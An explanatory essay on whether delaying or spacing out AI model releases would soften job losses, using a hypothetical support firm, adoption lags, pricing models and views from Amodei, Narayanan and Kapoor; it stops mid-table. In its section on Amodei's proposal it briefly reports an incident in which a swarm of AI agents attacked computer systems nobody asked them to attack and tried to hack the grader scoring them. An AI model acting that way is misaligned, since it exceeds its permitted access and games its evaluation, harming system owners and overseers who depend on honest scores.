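# Can pacing AI model releases soften job losses?

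## How a model release could affect jobs, and what pacing means

Pacing means deliberately delaying, spacing out or restricting the release of new AI models. The models are general-purpose systems such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. They write text and code, answer questions and carry out long office tasks with little supervision. Businesses rent them over the internet and now use them for some work that people used to do.

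People disagree about whether slower AI model releases would soften job losses. One view is that a slower transition does less damage and that the pace of releases helps determine its speed. Another is that release dates hardly matter, because firms adopt new technology only as fast as they can reorganise. A third is that it would be better to slow the use of AI in workplaces than to slow releases. All three views concern the same chain of events, from a model's development to its effect on jobs.

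### From a trained model to a job

A hypothetical firm employs 200 agents to answer calls and chat messages for online shops. Its current software can tell a customer where a parcel is but can't settle a disputed refund. A developer is training a model that can settle these disputes.

Chips, money and research ideas limit how fast the developer can do that, but AI has begun to speed up the work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models increasingly help build their successors.

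The next step is the release, meaning the date and terms (price, limits, permitted users) on which a model becomes available outside its developer. The terms can matter as much as the date. *‘New and Improved’ in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google. ARD #154* (Parekh, 2026) describes how Anthropic sold one model in two forms in September 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, while only vetted cybersecurity and life-science organisations could use Mythos 5.1, which had looser restraints. Anthropic also cut by 75% what it charges when a model re-reads text it has already processed. Our support firm would feed the same policy manual into every chat, so that price cut might matter more to it than any new ability. Developers time releases by their own testing and by what rivals are doing, and sometimes a model isn't ready. Google's chief executive had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but it still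 hadn't appeared in early September, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026).

Then the firm has to adopt the model. Adoption is a firm's use of a technology in its regular work. Having access to it or running a pilot with five agents doesn't count. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, lists the usual causes of delay: customer data scattered across dozens of old and incompatible systems, new security holes, unsettled liability for a machine's mistakes, licensing rules in some professions, and the need to redraw jobs and lines of responsibility. Complementary investment is the money a firm spends on data, software, training and reorganisation before the technology pays off. The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and a firm or country using it. Diffusion is the spread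 of adoption across firms and tasks over time, often drawn as an S-shaped curve. The capability overhang is the work that released models can already do but that firms have not yet given them.

One of the main disagreements is over how long this takes. Those Tawil calls "the alarmed" expect employers to move fast, because software is cheap and works around the clock, and because slow firms will lose out to lean new competitors. "The patient" expect reorganisation to take years or even decades.

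Adoption affects jobs only by moving tasks from workers to machines. Displacement is the loss of jobs or hours when a machine takes over tasks that workers did. The support firm might hand over parcel queries and simple refunds in the first month but keep people on angry callers and suspected fraud for years. What it hands over, and when, depends largely on reliability. As Tawil points out, a model that is right 99% of the time may still need a person to check everything it produces, which reduces the saving. It also depends on how closely the tasks are linked. If an agent has to understand the refund to calm a customer down, splitting the two tasks between a person and a model is a bad idea.

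Suppose the firm eventually finds that it needs 120 agents instead of 200. It can lay off the other 80 or find them other work, perhaps selling or checking the model's answers. It can also rely on attrition, which means not replacing people who leave. If 40 agents quit in a normal year, the 80 posts are gone in two years without layoffs. If the business is growing, it can instead not open posts it would otherwise have opened. Not replacing and not hiring are gentler on existing staff, but they hurt the people who would have got those jobs, many of them young. Tawil cites Stanford research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, though other researchers dispute that AI has had much effect on the labour market so far.

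At this last stage, the effect on jobs depends a good deal on demand. If cheaper support leads shops to offer more of it, the firm may keep its agents busy, but if shops want the same amount as before, the firm saves money by cutting its payroll. Tawil describes an employer who replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one attendant, which raises output per worker but reduces employment. Customer service looks like one of the more vulnerable areas. Even many people who expect slow change think its jobs will decline significantly within fifteen years.

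So there are several steps between a model's release and a job loss. Pass-through is the number of months by which adoption moves when a release moves by one month. It is close to one if the support firm has cleaned up its records, trained its managers and is only waiting for a model that can handle refunds. If the firm needs two more years to merge its databases whichever model is on sale, pass-through is close to zero.

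### How often new models come out

Pacing would have to slow a very fast release schedule. On 18 November 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. A day earlier the company had reported on two new OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Google had been aiming for something like this pace since the summer, when its chief executive spoke of "releasing models almost at a monthly cadence", as 9to5Google (2026) reported in July. By early September Google had released four models in its cheaper Flash line in 106 days. That count excludes its other models, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the autumn pace is clearly quicker.

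The other developers are no slower. In the first week of September, Anthropic released its new Fable and Mythos models on Tuesday, Meta and Google followed on Wednesday, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on Thursday, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC reporting. Late that month, Anthropic and OpenAI released five more models between them in about a week, most of them marketed as cheaper (*Last Week in AI #345*, 2026). *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, counts eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between the start of the year and 22 September, or one every 19 days between them. A chart in the article puts the interval at 73 days in 2023. Ten Chinese developers added at least 28 flagships over the same months of 2026. The outlet used its own judgement about which models were flagships,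 so another count would differ somewhat.

Many of these releases are small improvements. Neon scored one point above Google's previous model on Artificial Analysis' index, and its main attraction was a cost per task about 17% lower. Delaying such a release by a month would deprive the support firm of little more than a discount. Customers who already use AI also change models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from the web-hosting company Vercel that put a model's half-life at six weeks. But that figure measures switching between models, so it is a poor guide to how long a firm with no AI in its regular work takes to start. Frequent releases may even delay some buyers. IT之家 describes executives and IT managers spending a lot of time comparing products and prices, and quotes the head of one AI start-up who considers "model fatigue"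 a real problem.

### Four things people call "slowing AI"

The phrase covers four different policies, and they act on different parts of the chain.

Slowing research means that a developer trains its next model later or improves it more gradually. Anthropic has done some of this. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to work on its alignment, or making it behave as intended. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on better ones. Amodei uses "pacing the frontier" to mean this kind of slowing, with safety as the main purpose and economic disruption as one risk among several. Developers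 control it, and governments could control it by law. For the support firm, it would delay future models but not affect those already on sale.

Delaying a release is different because the model already exists. The developer keeps it in-house or restricts it to a few users, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The developer, or a government with legal power to block a launch, can impose the delay, which lasts only as long as the model stays on the developer's own computers. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters. Research continues during the delay, so a better model may replace the delayed one before it goes on sale, and customers then face a bigger jump in capability when the delay ends.

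Spacing releases out means setting a minimum interval between them. Any developer can do this with its own products, but if Google left a six-month gap between releases, the support firm would buy its refund model from OpenAI instead. The interval has to cover the whole industry to work, so rivals must agree to it or a government must impose it. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination on pace are legally difficult and would need government support.

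Limits on use at work restrict what employers may do with a model without changing its release. A law might require a person to decide every refund above a certain sum, or a union contract might ban layoffs caused by automation. Legislatures, regulators and employers can set these limits, as can unions with bargaining power. Licensing rules in medicine, law and finance already limit use for some tasks. Unlike a delayed release or a longer interval between releases, limits on use also apply to models that are already out, and so to the capability overhang.

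Pacing here means deliberately delaying, restricting or spacing out model releases. The delay to Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro does not count, whatever its effect on customers, because the schedule slipped unintentionally.

### Size, speed and postponement

People often confuse the size of a labour shock, the total number of jobs eventually lost, with its speed, the number lost in a given year. The support firm's loss of 80 posts is the same size whether it happens in a single month or over two years of attrition, but the speed would matter to the agents.

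Speed matters most relative to adjustment capacity, the number of displaced workers that training systems and hiring employers can absorb in a year. Consider a hypothetical region with 50 firms like this one that cut 4,000 jobs in all, and an adjustment capacity of 1,000 workers a year. The table shows how many workers are still without work at the end of each year.

| How the 4,000 jobs go | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
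|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in year 1 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All in year 2 (postponed) | 0 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 a year for four years (spread out) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Spreading the job losses out prevents a queue of jobless people from forming, at least in this simplified example, where every worker who loses a job can take any job that opens. Postponing all the losses by a year produces the same queue a year later. A delayed release could do either. If all 50 firms are waiting for the same model and adopt it the week it appears, a year's delay only postpones the losses.

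A year's delay can still be worthwhile if the region uses it to prepare. Suppose the region doubles its adjustment capacity to 2,000 before the losses begin. Then 2,000 people are out of work at the end of year 2 and none a year later, far fewer than without the preparation. If the region doesn't prepare, workers still benefit from another year of wages, but then they face the same crowded job market.

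### What a "yes" depends on

Pacing model releases can soften job losses only if four conditions all hold. If any of them holds only weakly, the benefit is smaller.

1. Speed matters for harm. A given number of lost jobs has to do more damage when the losses come quickly. If the region's agents would end up equally badly off on a slow schedule, pacing can put off the harm and cannot reduce it.

2. Releases affect speed. Pass-through has to be well above zero. With a pass-through of one third, a six-month delay moves adoption by two months, and firms working through a large overhang of things that older models can already do might not notice even that.

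3. Developers or governments can hold releases back. They would have to do it across rival companies, across countries and in the face of open-weight models, for long enough to matter to an employer.

4. The time gained helps workers. Either the losses spread out, so that attrition and ordinary hiring can take up more of them, or somebody spends the extra months on training, income support or new jobs. A refund agent whose post disappears next autumn instead of this one, with no new skill and no vacancy to apply for, has had a year's more pay.

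## The case for pacing releases

Most people who want to slow AI are worried about something other than jobs, so anyone who wants to pace releases to protect workers has to borrow arguments made for other purposes. The best known of these arguments is about safety.

### What Amodei proposes

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. The first is that AI now speeds up its own development. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring them. Neither reason concerns employment, which is covered only by the "serious economic disruption" on his list of risks.

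His argument depends on what people could do with more time. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous model behaves, whereas they can learn a great deal from today's. He believes that if slowing down gave developers even one or two more years before models become critically capable, and they spent that time on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going badly wrong. Society would also have longer to debate how to use the technology. One can make a similar argument for protecting workers, with the extra time going to retraining and income support instead of alignment research.

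Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The second step covers releases. *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, by 龙, reports on a CBS interview of 13 September in which Amodei said that companies should jointly set safety standards for releases, and perhaps standards for how often they release, with the government taking part.

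Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed this up at the end of November with five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. But he recommends a longer wait for every leading developer, in addition to the 14-day wait and the training delay that Anthropic has imposed on itself. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) gives the lengths of these delays, and the table compares them with an older delay to Anthropic's first model.

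| Delay | Length | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period Amodei recommends for all leading developers | 60 to 90 days at first | Use of a new frontier model in research on better ones |
| Waiting period Anthropic has adopted as an experiment | 14 days | The same |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Training of a future model |
| Release of the first Claude | About six months | Sale of an existing model |

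Only the last of these is a release delay. Even during its 14-day wait, Anthropic can sell the new model to the support firm.

At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back the first Claude, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure whether the model was safe and whether it wanted to start a race. He thinks Anthropic arguably gave up the chance to have ChatGPT's moment itself. Protecting jobs was not a reason for the delay. The episode mostly shows that a developer can delay a product for half a year, and that another company may launch one in the meantime.

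It is unclear whether the newer delays are long enough to matter. Lotz reported that Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day period so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop.

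The closest thing to an estimate of the effect on jobs comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) modelled how long each measure would delay an AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about three and a half to five months, presumably because the wait recurs with each new model. Anthropic's 14 days would delay it by about four weeks if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. The delay to pretraining would hold up dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this.

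These figures are medians from very wide distributions. The longer estimate also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland acknowledges is generous. It refers to when a machine could do the work, not when employers would adopt it. If one third of the delay in capability passed through to adoption, as in the earlier illustration, a delay of three and a half to five months would push adoption back by five to seven weeks.

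Amodei does want governments to be able to stop a release. In the passage of Part 2 that Lifland quotes, the government could block a commercial launch, or a developer's internal use of a model, if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had limited this power to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three, although the wording in Part 2 could be stretched to cover mass unemployment. Under the essay's limits, a regulator could not block a model that settles refunds on the grounds that 4,000 agents would lose their jobs.

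### The argument about jobs

Anthropic also made its economic argument in June 2026, in a policy framework on AI's impact on work that considers the possibility of AI becoming a general substitute for human labour (Anthropic, 2026). When a machine takes over one kind of task, workers can move to another, but they would have fewer alternatives if AI could do most cognitive work. In his June essay, Amodei adds that AI may change the economy far faster than earlier technologies did.

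Anthropic then argues that an economy can move only so many people into new work. It notes that many American states still run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that could not handle the volume of claims during the pandemic and took months to deliver emergency extensions. Traditional government retraining has a mixed record, although short courses tied to particular employers have done better. Systems that recommend vacancies to jobseekers have had modest effects. If AI does become a general substitute, Anthropic writes, realistic combinations of such policies "may fail to deliver a stable, full-employment equilibrium".

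If it were easy to compensate the people who lose out, the better policy would be to let AI spread as quickly as possible and pay them out of the gains, as a defender of fast release could argue. Anthropic argues that the tools for redistribution are imperfect, and that when a technology causes large disruption under those conditions, economic theory favours steering or sequencing its rollout. It cites work by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. Models of "optimal gradualism", in which a government deliberately slows automation to spare workers, are closely related.

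Slowing releases would also give governments time to put better measures in place. Anthropic's framework has three tiers of measures, for unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and above any historical peak. Each tier is meant to give workers and governments time to adapt and to judge whether they need the next one. The first tier includes accounts that would give every American a financial stake in the economy. Because the accounts compound slowly, Anthropic proposes that governments start them before disruption is visible.

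Suppose the 50 support firms from the earlier example employ 10,000 agents, a fifth of whom quit each year. Three new models will together eliminate 4,000 posts, and the firms adopt each one as soon as it is released. If the models come out four months apart, all 4,000 posts go within a year. At most 2,000 agents will have quit by then, so the firms lay off at least 2,000 people. If the models come out a year apart, the firms need to cut about 1,330 posts a year, which attrition can cover without layoffs. This is the most favorable case for pacing releases. It depends on a pass-through of one and on no other developer selling a similar model between releases.

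Anthropic itself would slow layoffs rather than model releases. If disruption reached the second tier, at around 10% unemployment, it would support government rules and incentives "at the firm level that manage the pace of displacement", which would act on employers' decisions to cut jobs. The measures Amodei lists in June take the same approach: tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, wage insurance for people who take a lower-paid job, training grants, and better matching of workers to vacancies. He says policy can buy time "by slowing down job loss", but he doesn't propose holding back models to do it.

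The 10% trigger would be a poor fit for release dates because the models responsible would already be on sale by the time unemployment reached 10%. Anyone who wants to protect workers by timing releases would have to act earlier, on a forecast. Anthropic says it calibrated its recommendations to the spread of capabilities that already exist or will arrive within roughly a year, which is some reason to think it expects a good deal of disruption from models that a later delay could not affect.

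In early December, Amodei came closer to arguing for pacing. 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026) reported him as saying that AI deployment may need to slow because of the risk to jobs. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) has him saying that job risks could affect when AI systems are introduced in the United States. The first is a recommendation and the second is closer to a forecast, but both are paraphrases, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact wording. "Deployment" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a developer putting a model on sale or an employer using it.

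He made the remark while opposing a pause by the American industry alone. According to 格隆汇, he thinks the industry should consider a global pause if each side could verify that the others were complying. He thinks such an agreement is extremely unlikely but would try for it. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he prefers broader measures to a halt, including national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation (training one model on another's output).

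### Gradual release, as other laboratories see it

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a gradual transition to very capable AI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to adapt and to adjust the economy and the law. He concluded that OpenAI should put successively stronger systems into use. On this view, regular releases soften the shock that would come from a long gap between releases followed by a much stronger model.

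Altman has since moved somewhat closer to Amodei's position. He and other industry leaders supported a voluntary slowdown in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also said at Davos in January 2026 that a somewhat slower pace would help society get the transition right, though slowing down would take coordination. Neither proposed delaying finished models to protect jobs.

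Because research continues while a release waits, a developer can offer small steps at long intervals only if it slows the research too. The strongest case for pacing therefore probably combines Amodei's slower development with Altman's frequent, modest releases. This is a more demanding policy than delaying a launch by a few months.

### Slowing use through the price

Economists have worked out more carefully what a developer that cares about workers should do, but they studied its prices, not the timing of its releases. *The Price of Intelligence* (2025), by Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo, derives pricing rules for AI firms that care about more than profit and applies them to American data.

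A simplified version, with one product and one kind of worker, shows the logic. A developer sells AI by the unit at price *p*. Each unit costs *c* to supply. The elasticity of demand, *ε*, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Each unit that customers use costs displaced workers *H* in lost income. The developer cares about its profit, and it gives a weight *λ*, between 0 and 1, to everyone else's gains and losses. So it maximises

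profit + *λ* × (customers' gains − *H* × units sold)

and the price that does this is

*p* = (*c* + *λH*) / (1 − (1 − *λ*)/*ε*).

A developer's concern for society affects its price in two opposite ways. The numerator is the cost of a unit, including the part of workers' losses that the developer takes into account, so concern for workers raises the price. The denominator reflects market power. A developer that cares only about profit (*λ* = 0) adds the full monopoly markup, while one that also cares about its customers adds less, because a high price keeps some of them from using something that would benefit them.

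Suppose a unit costs $1 and *ε* is 2. The table shows the price set by a developer that maximises profit, by one that puts a weight of one half on both customers and workers, and by a cautious one that puts the same weight on workers but ignores customers' gains.

| Workers' loss per unit | Profit only | Customers and workers | Workers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.00 | $1.33 | $2.00 |
| $1 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
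| $2 | $2.00 | $2.67 | $4.00 |

The developer that cares about everybody charges more than the profit-maximising price only if workers lose more than $1 per unit, which is the margin a pure profit-maximiser would earn. The cautious developer charges more whenever workers lose anything. The extra charge should shrink over time, because *H* is large while displaced workers are still looking for work and falls as they find it.

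Lehr and Restrepo's results with American data show the same split. A firm that values both profit and overall welfare should price closer to its costs, because efficiency gains outweigh concern about who loses. A firm whose priority is a stable labour market should charge more than the profit-maximising price in the short run, especially if its AI may displace low-paid workers. This only partly supports slowing down, because a developer that cared more about total benefit than about disruption would make AI cheaper.

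Raising prices is also more selective than withholding a model. If the developer raises the price of refund handling, the support firm will still use AI on the refunds where it saves most and keep people on the rest. Withholding the model stops all of those uses, along with uses that threaten nobody's job. A higher price can apply to models already on sale, if the developer still controls them, and it can be lowered gradually. The developer also keeps earning revenue, so persuading it to raise prices may be easier than persuading it to shelve a product. However, prices have been falling lately.

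### No one has shown that a delay saves jobs

None of these texts, however, shows that delaying a release slows layoffs. Amodei's delays are for safety, Anthropic's economic proposals target employers, Lifland's model covers what AI can do but not the effect on jobs, and Lehr and Restrepo's approach slows AI use through its price. Any version of the argument that relies on a link between when a model is released and when employers cut jobs assumes that link.

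Defenders can reasonably reply that nobody has tried pacing releases to protect jobs. The delays so far have been short, have involved one company at a time, and had other purposes, so they would have had little visible effect on employment figures even if the idea were sound. Pacing could also help without affecting every employer, if it slowed the firms that are only waiting for a better model, because their cuts would come in a rush. And a mistaken delay is easier to correct than a mistaken release, because the developer can end a delay at any time, whereas customers who have rebuilt their operations around a model, or downloaded an open-weight one, won't easily go back.

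I find this last point the most persuasive, but each month of delay also holds back whatever good the model would have done. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, takes that drawback seriously. The argument is good enough to justify trying a delay and measuring what happens to hiring and layoffs, but not to justify telling a refund agent that a later release will protect her job.

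## The case that release dates barely matter

The case for pacing rests on the assumption that employers cut jobs sooner when better models arrive sooner. Critics accept that AI may eventually change most office work, but they think the timing depends on employers' records, habits and rules, so holding back a finished model for six months would change very little.

### Why better models spread slowly

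The fullest version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect AI to have large effects. They split a technology's progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption and diffusion follow, and if the technology is disruptive enough, diffusion may have to wait for organisations, norms and laws to change. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan uses programming as an example. A language model is the invention, a code editor with AI inside it is the product, and people making simple apps with it are the early adopters.

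A release comes fairly early in that sequence, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the stages after it to take decades. Much of what an organisation knows is in its employees' heads, so each workplace has to fit the product to its own work. Firms are wary of sharing sensitive data, so they learn little from one another. Where mistakes are dangerous, testing is rightly slow. Epic's tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they have already spotted the infection. A more powerful model trained on the same records would probably have made the same mistake.

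Narayanan and Kapoor write, "Adoption is about software use, not availability." They think their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. If so, it should also hold when a developer slows down a little.

Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), reports that ChatGPT had offered "thinking" models, which reason through a problem before answering, for almost a year, yet fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically. So a release did change behaviour, largely because it made an existing ability easier to use. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that release dates matter a little, and they concede that instant online access has probably made technology spread slightly faster than it did when people had to wait for computers to get cheaper.

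They have kept this view as models have improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep rising quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace. They point out that some of the AI industry's harshest critics share its chief executives' assumption that capability decides what happens to society. These critics include people who want to protect the public mainly by slowing improvements in AI. The three accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but they object to treating preservation of the status quo as a goal in itself, as when cities resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

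Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, holds a similar view. He expects AI to get "really, really good" but to enter the economy more slowly than people think, according to NPR's report on Anthropic's new economic model (2026). *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents the model and three scenarios for the years to 2030. In the mildest, unemployment rises by about a tenth of a percentage point. In the most extreme, NPR reports, nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones. The scenarios differ partly in their assumed speed of adoption, and the economists do not say which they think is most likely.

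This argument applies to jobs, not safety. In a May 2026 post in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, Kapoor notes that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Release dates could therefore matter a great deal for hacking even if they hardly affect jobs.

### The argument, step by step

The reasoning about release dates comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

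1. A firm adopts a model only when the model can do the work and the firm is ready to use it.
2. Whichever of these comes later sets the date of adoption.
3. For most firms and most tasks, readiness comes later.
4. Moving the release does not change when the firm will be ready.

Therefore moving the release, within limits, does not move adoption.

If the support firm finishes merging its customer databases in the spring of 2028, it makes no difference to the refund agents whether a model that can do their work comes out in January or July 2027, because the firm cannot use it until 2028. This holds only within limits, since a delay past the spring of 2028 would leave the firm waiting for the model. The conclusion covers delays of a few months, which is as long as any developer has held back a finished general-purpose model so far.

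The third premise is empirical, and people in the industry mostly agree with it. The analyst firm Futurum wrote in July 2026 that integration and procurement now hold adoption back more than raw capability does. In many cases, according to its *AI Isn't Coming For Your Job Yet and Maybe Never Will* (2026), products can already do more than most buyers are ready for. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* describes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI's Fidji Simo making much the same point. Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, called closing the gap between what models can do and how people use them "the biggest story in AI in 2026". But this agreement is weak evidence, because a company whose product has disappointed some customers has an obvious reason to blame the way they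 use it.

The fourth premise is easier to overlook and probably weaker. Suppose the support firm can prepare only by running the model on real refunds, seeing where it fails and rewriting the procedures. A six-month delay would then push back the preparation by six months as well, and slow and fast firms alike would adopt six months later. Narayanan's own account of how products improve makes this a real worry. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra summarizes his account by saying that developers have to let a travel-booking agent fail in the real world before they can fix it, so they must wait for the data and find people willing to test it. That process can hardly start before the release.

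A defender can reply that most preparation isn't tied to a particular model. A merged database works with any model, and a manager who has learned to check one model's refunds can check the next one's. This seems right for a firm that has already used AI for a year or two. It is less convincing for a new kind of product, which nobody has had a chance to practise on. Most releases are modest improvements on models that firms can already buy, so the fourth premise probably holds for most of them, but the exceptions are the releases that matter most for a pacing policy.

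### What firms could do with the models they already have

If every developer stopped releasing models tomorrow, firms would still have many existing AI capabilities to put to use. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thinks that even if AI development stopped, a substantial part of white-collar work would still change over the next five to ten years, often unrecognisably, as people work out how to use what exists. *The AI Plateau* (gentic.news, March 2026) quoted this view, and developers have released many stronger models since.

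The overhang is older than that. Tawil describes a study of GPT-4, released in 2023, by researchers from OpenAI, Wharton and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They estimated that, with the software others were likely to build around it, GPT-4 could speed up more than half the tasks of over 46% of workers. Tawil also reports results from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks that take an experienced person about seven hours on average. Expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as good as or better than a professional's 83% of the time.

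Most customers use far less than this. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that, among subscribers who pay for the same plan, a heavy user (at the 95th percentile) uses seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the median user. Among people who use the business version of ChatGPT every month, 19% had never tried its data analysis, 14% had never tried its reasoning models and 12% had never used it to search. These figures are better evidence of unused capability than the sevenfold gap, which compares users with one another and counts heavy use whether or not it is useful.

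Old models also get more useful after their release, because people write better prompts and better software around them. This software, called a scaffold, gives a model memory, tools and a way to act on its surroundings. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues examined the claim in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter. They found that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines and that the scaffold gave the agents specialised roles, including one agent to catch cheating. The researchers could not tell how much of the result came from the new model and how much from the effort put into prompting it.

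This weakens the case for protecting jobs by holding back models, because a better prompt or scaffold doesn't require a model release. The support firm's software supplier could write one next week for a model it already rents. Developers also help customers adapt models. For example, OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models to their work.

The overhang argument makes it very unlikely that halting releases would stop displacement, but a halt might still slow it. Some of the ability of existing models goes unused because it costs more to set up than it would save. And models that do well on a clearly described day's work have done badly on whole projects. The Remote Labor Index, a test run by the company Scale AI, gives AI systems freelance jobs that would take a person several days. By March 2026 the best system had finished 4.17% of them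 to a professional standard, according to Tawil. That figure is already old for this field, but it suggests that the overhang in early 2026 was mostly the ability to do parts of jobs. An employer who wants to eliminate a whole job may have to wait for a later model, in which case the release date matters.

### Agents that need no reorganisation

The third premise fails if a firm can use a model without reorganising. Tawil's "alarmed" camp expects something close to this from "drop-in remote workers", AI agents that an employer could use much like a person working from home. An agent that reads the same screens and clicks the same buttons as a human employee doesn't need merged databases, so the support firm could give it a login and a copy of the refund policy.

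Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an agent would still lack the unwritten knowledge of the workplace, and that even in customer service its mistakes do enough damage to make learning on the job slow. They expect this learning to happen separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation. *Lab vs. Life*, a critique of their essay, relays the opposite suggestion that becoming extremely good at one kind of work, such as coding, may give an AI general skills that let it advance elsewhere without much feedback.

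According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan has said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The evidence so far is mixed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues accept that agents can now work for very long periods on certain kinds of task without getting stuck, but Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks where it is easy to verify success and open-ended ones. Handling refunds involves both kinds of task. A model can check whether a parcel came back within 30 days, but deciding whether to believe a customer who says the vase arrived broken takes judgement. The objection is therefore strong for the routine part of the firm's work, which a drop-in agent could take over soon after its release.

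### New firms

Past technologies often brought gains only after firms had reorganised around them, as factories did around electric motors, but a company that starts out with AI can skip that step. If a start-up with ten employees offers to handle the online shops' refunds for a third of the price, the support firm's readiness hardly matters, because it loses the contracts and has to cut jobs without having adopted AI itself.

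Switching to the start-up still takes the shops time. They have to connect their order systems to the start-up's, agree who pays for mistakes and trust a company with no record. In law or medicine, the start-up also needs a licence. These delays are shorter than those of rebuilding an old firm, and the shops need to go through them only once. For now, the stronger argument that release dates barely matter is that a start-up can already build its business on released models, so delaying the next one would not keep it out of the market. Delay would protect the support firm's agents only where the start-up is waiting for an ability that no model on sale yet has.

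### When reliability crosses a threshold

Some tasks become worth automating fully only when a model makes few enough mistakes, so a small improvement that gets it to that point can have a large effect on jobs. Suppose a support firm pays $5 for a human agent's time on each disputed refund. A model costs $0.50 per dispute, and each wrong decision that nobody catches costs $100. A person can check the model's work for $4 per dispute and catch every mistake.

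| Model's error rate | Cost with the model alone | Cost with model and checker | Cheapest choice | Wages paid per dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $8.50 | $4.50 | Model and checker | $4 |
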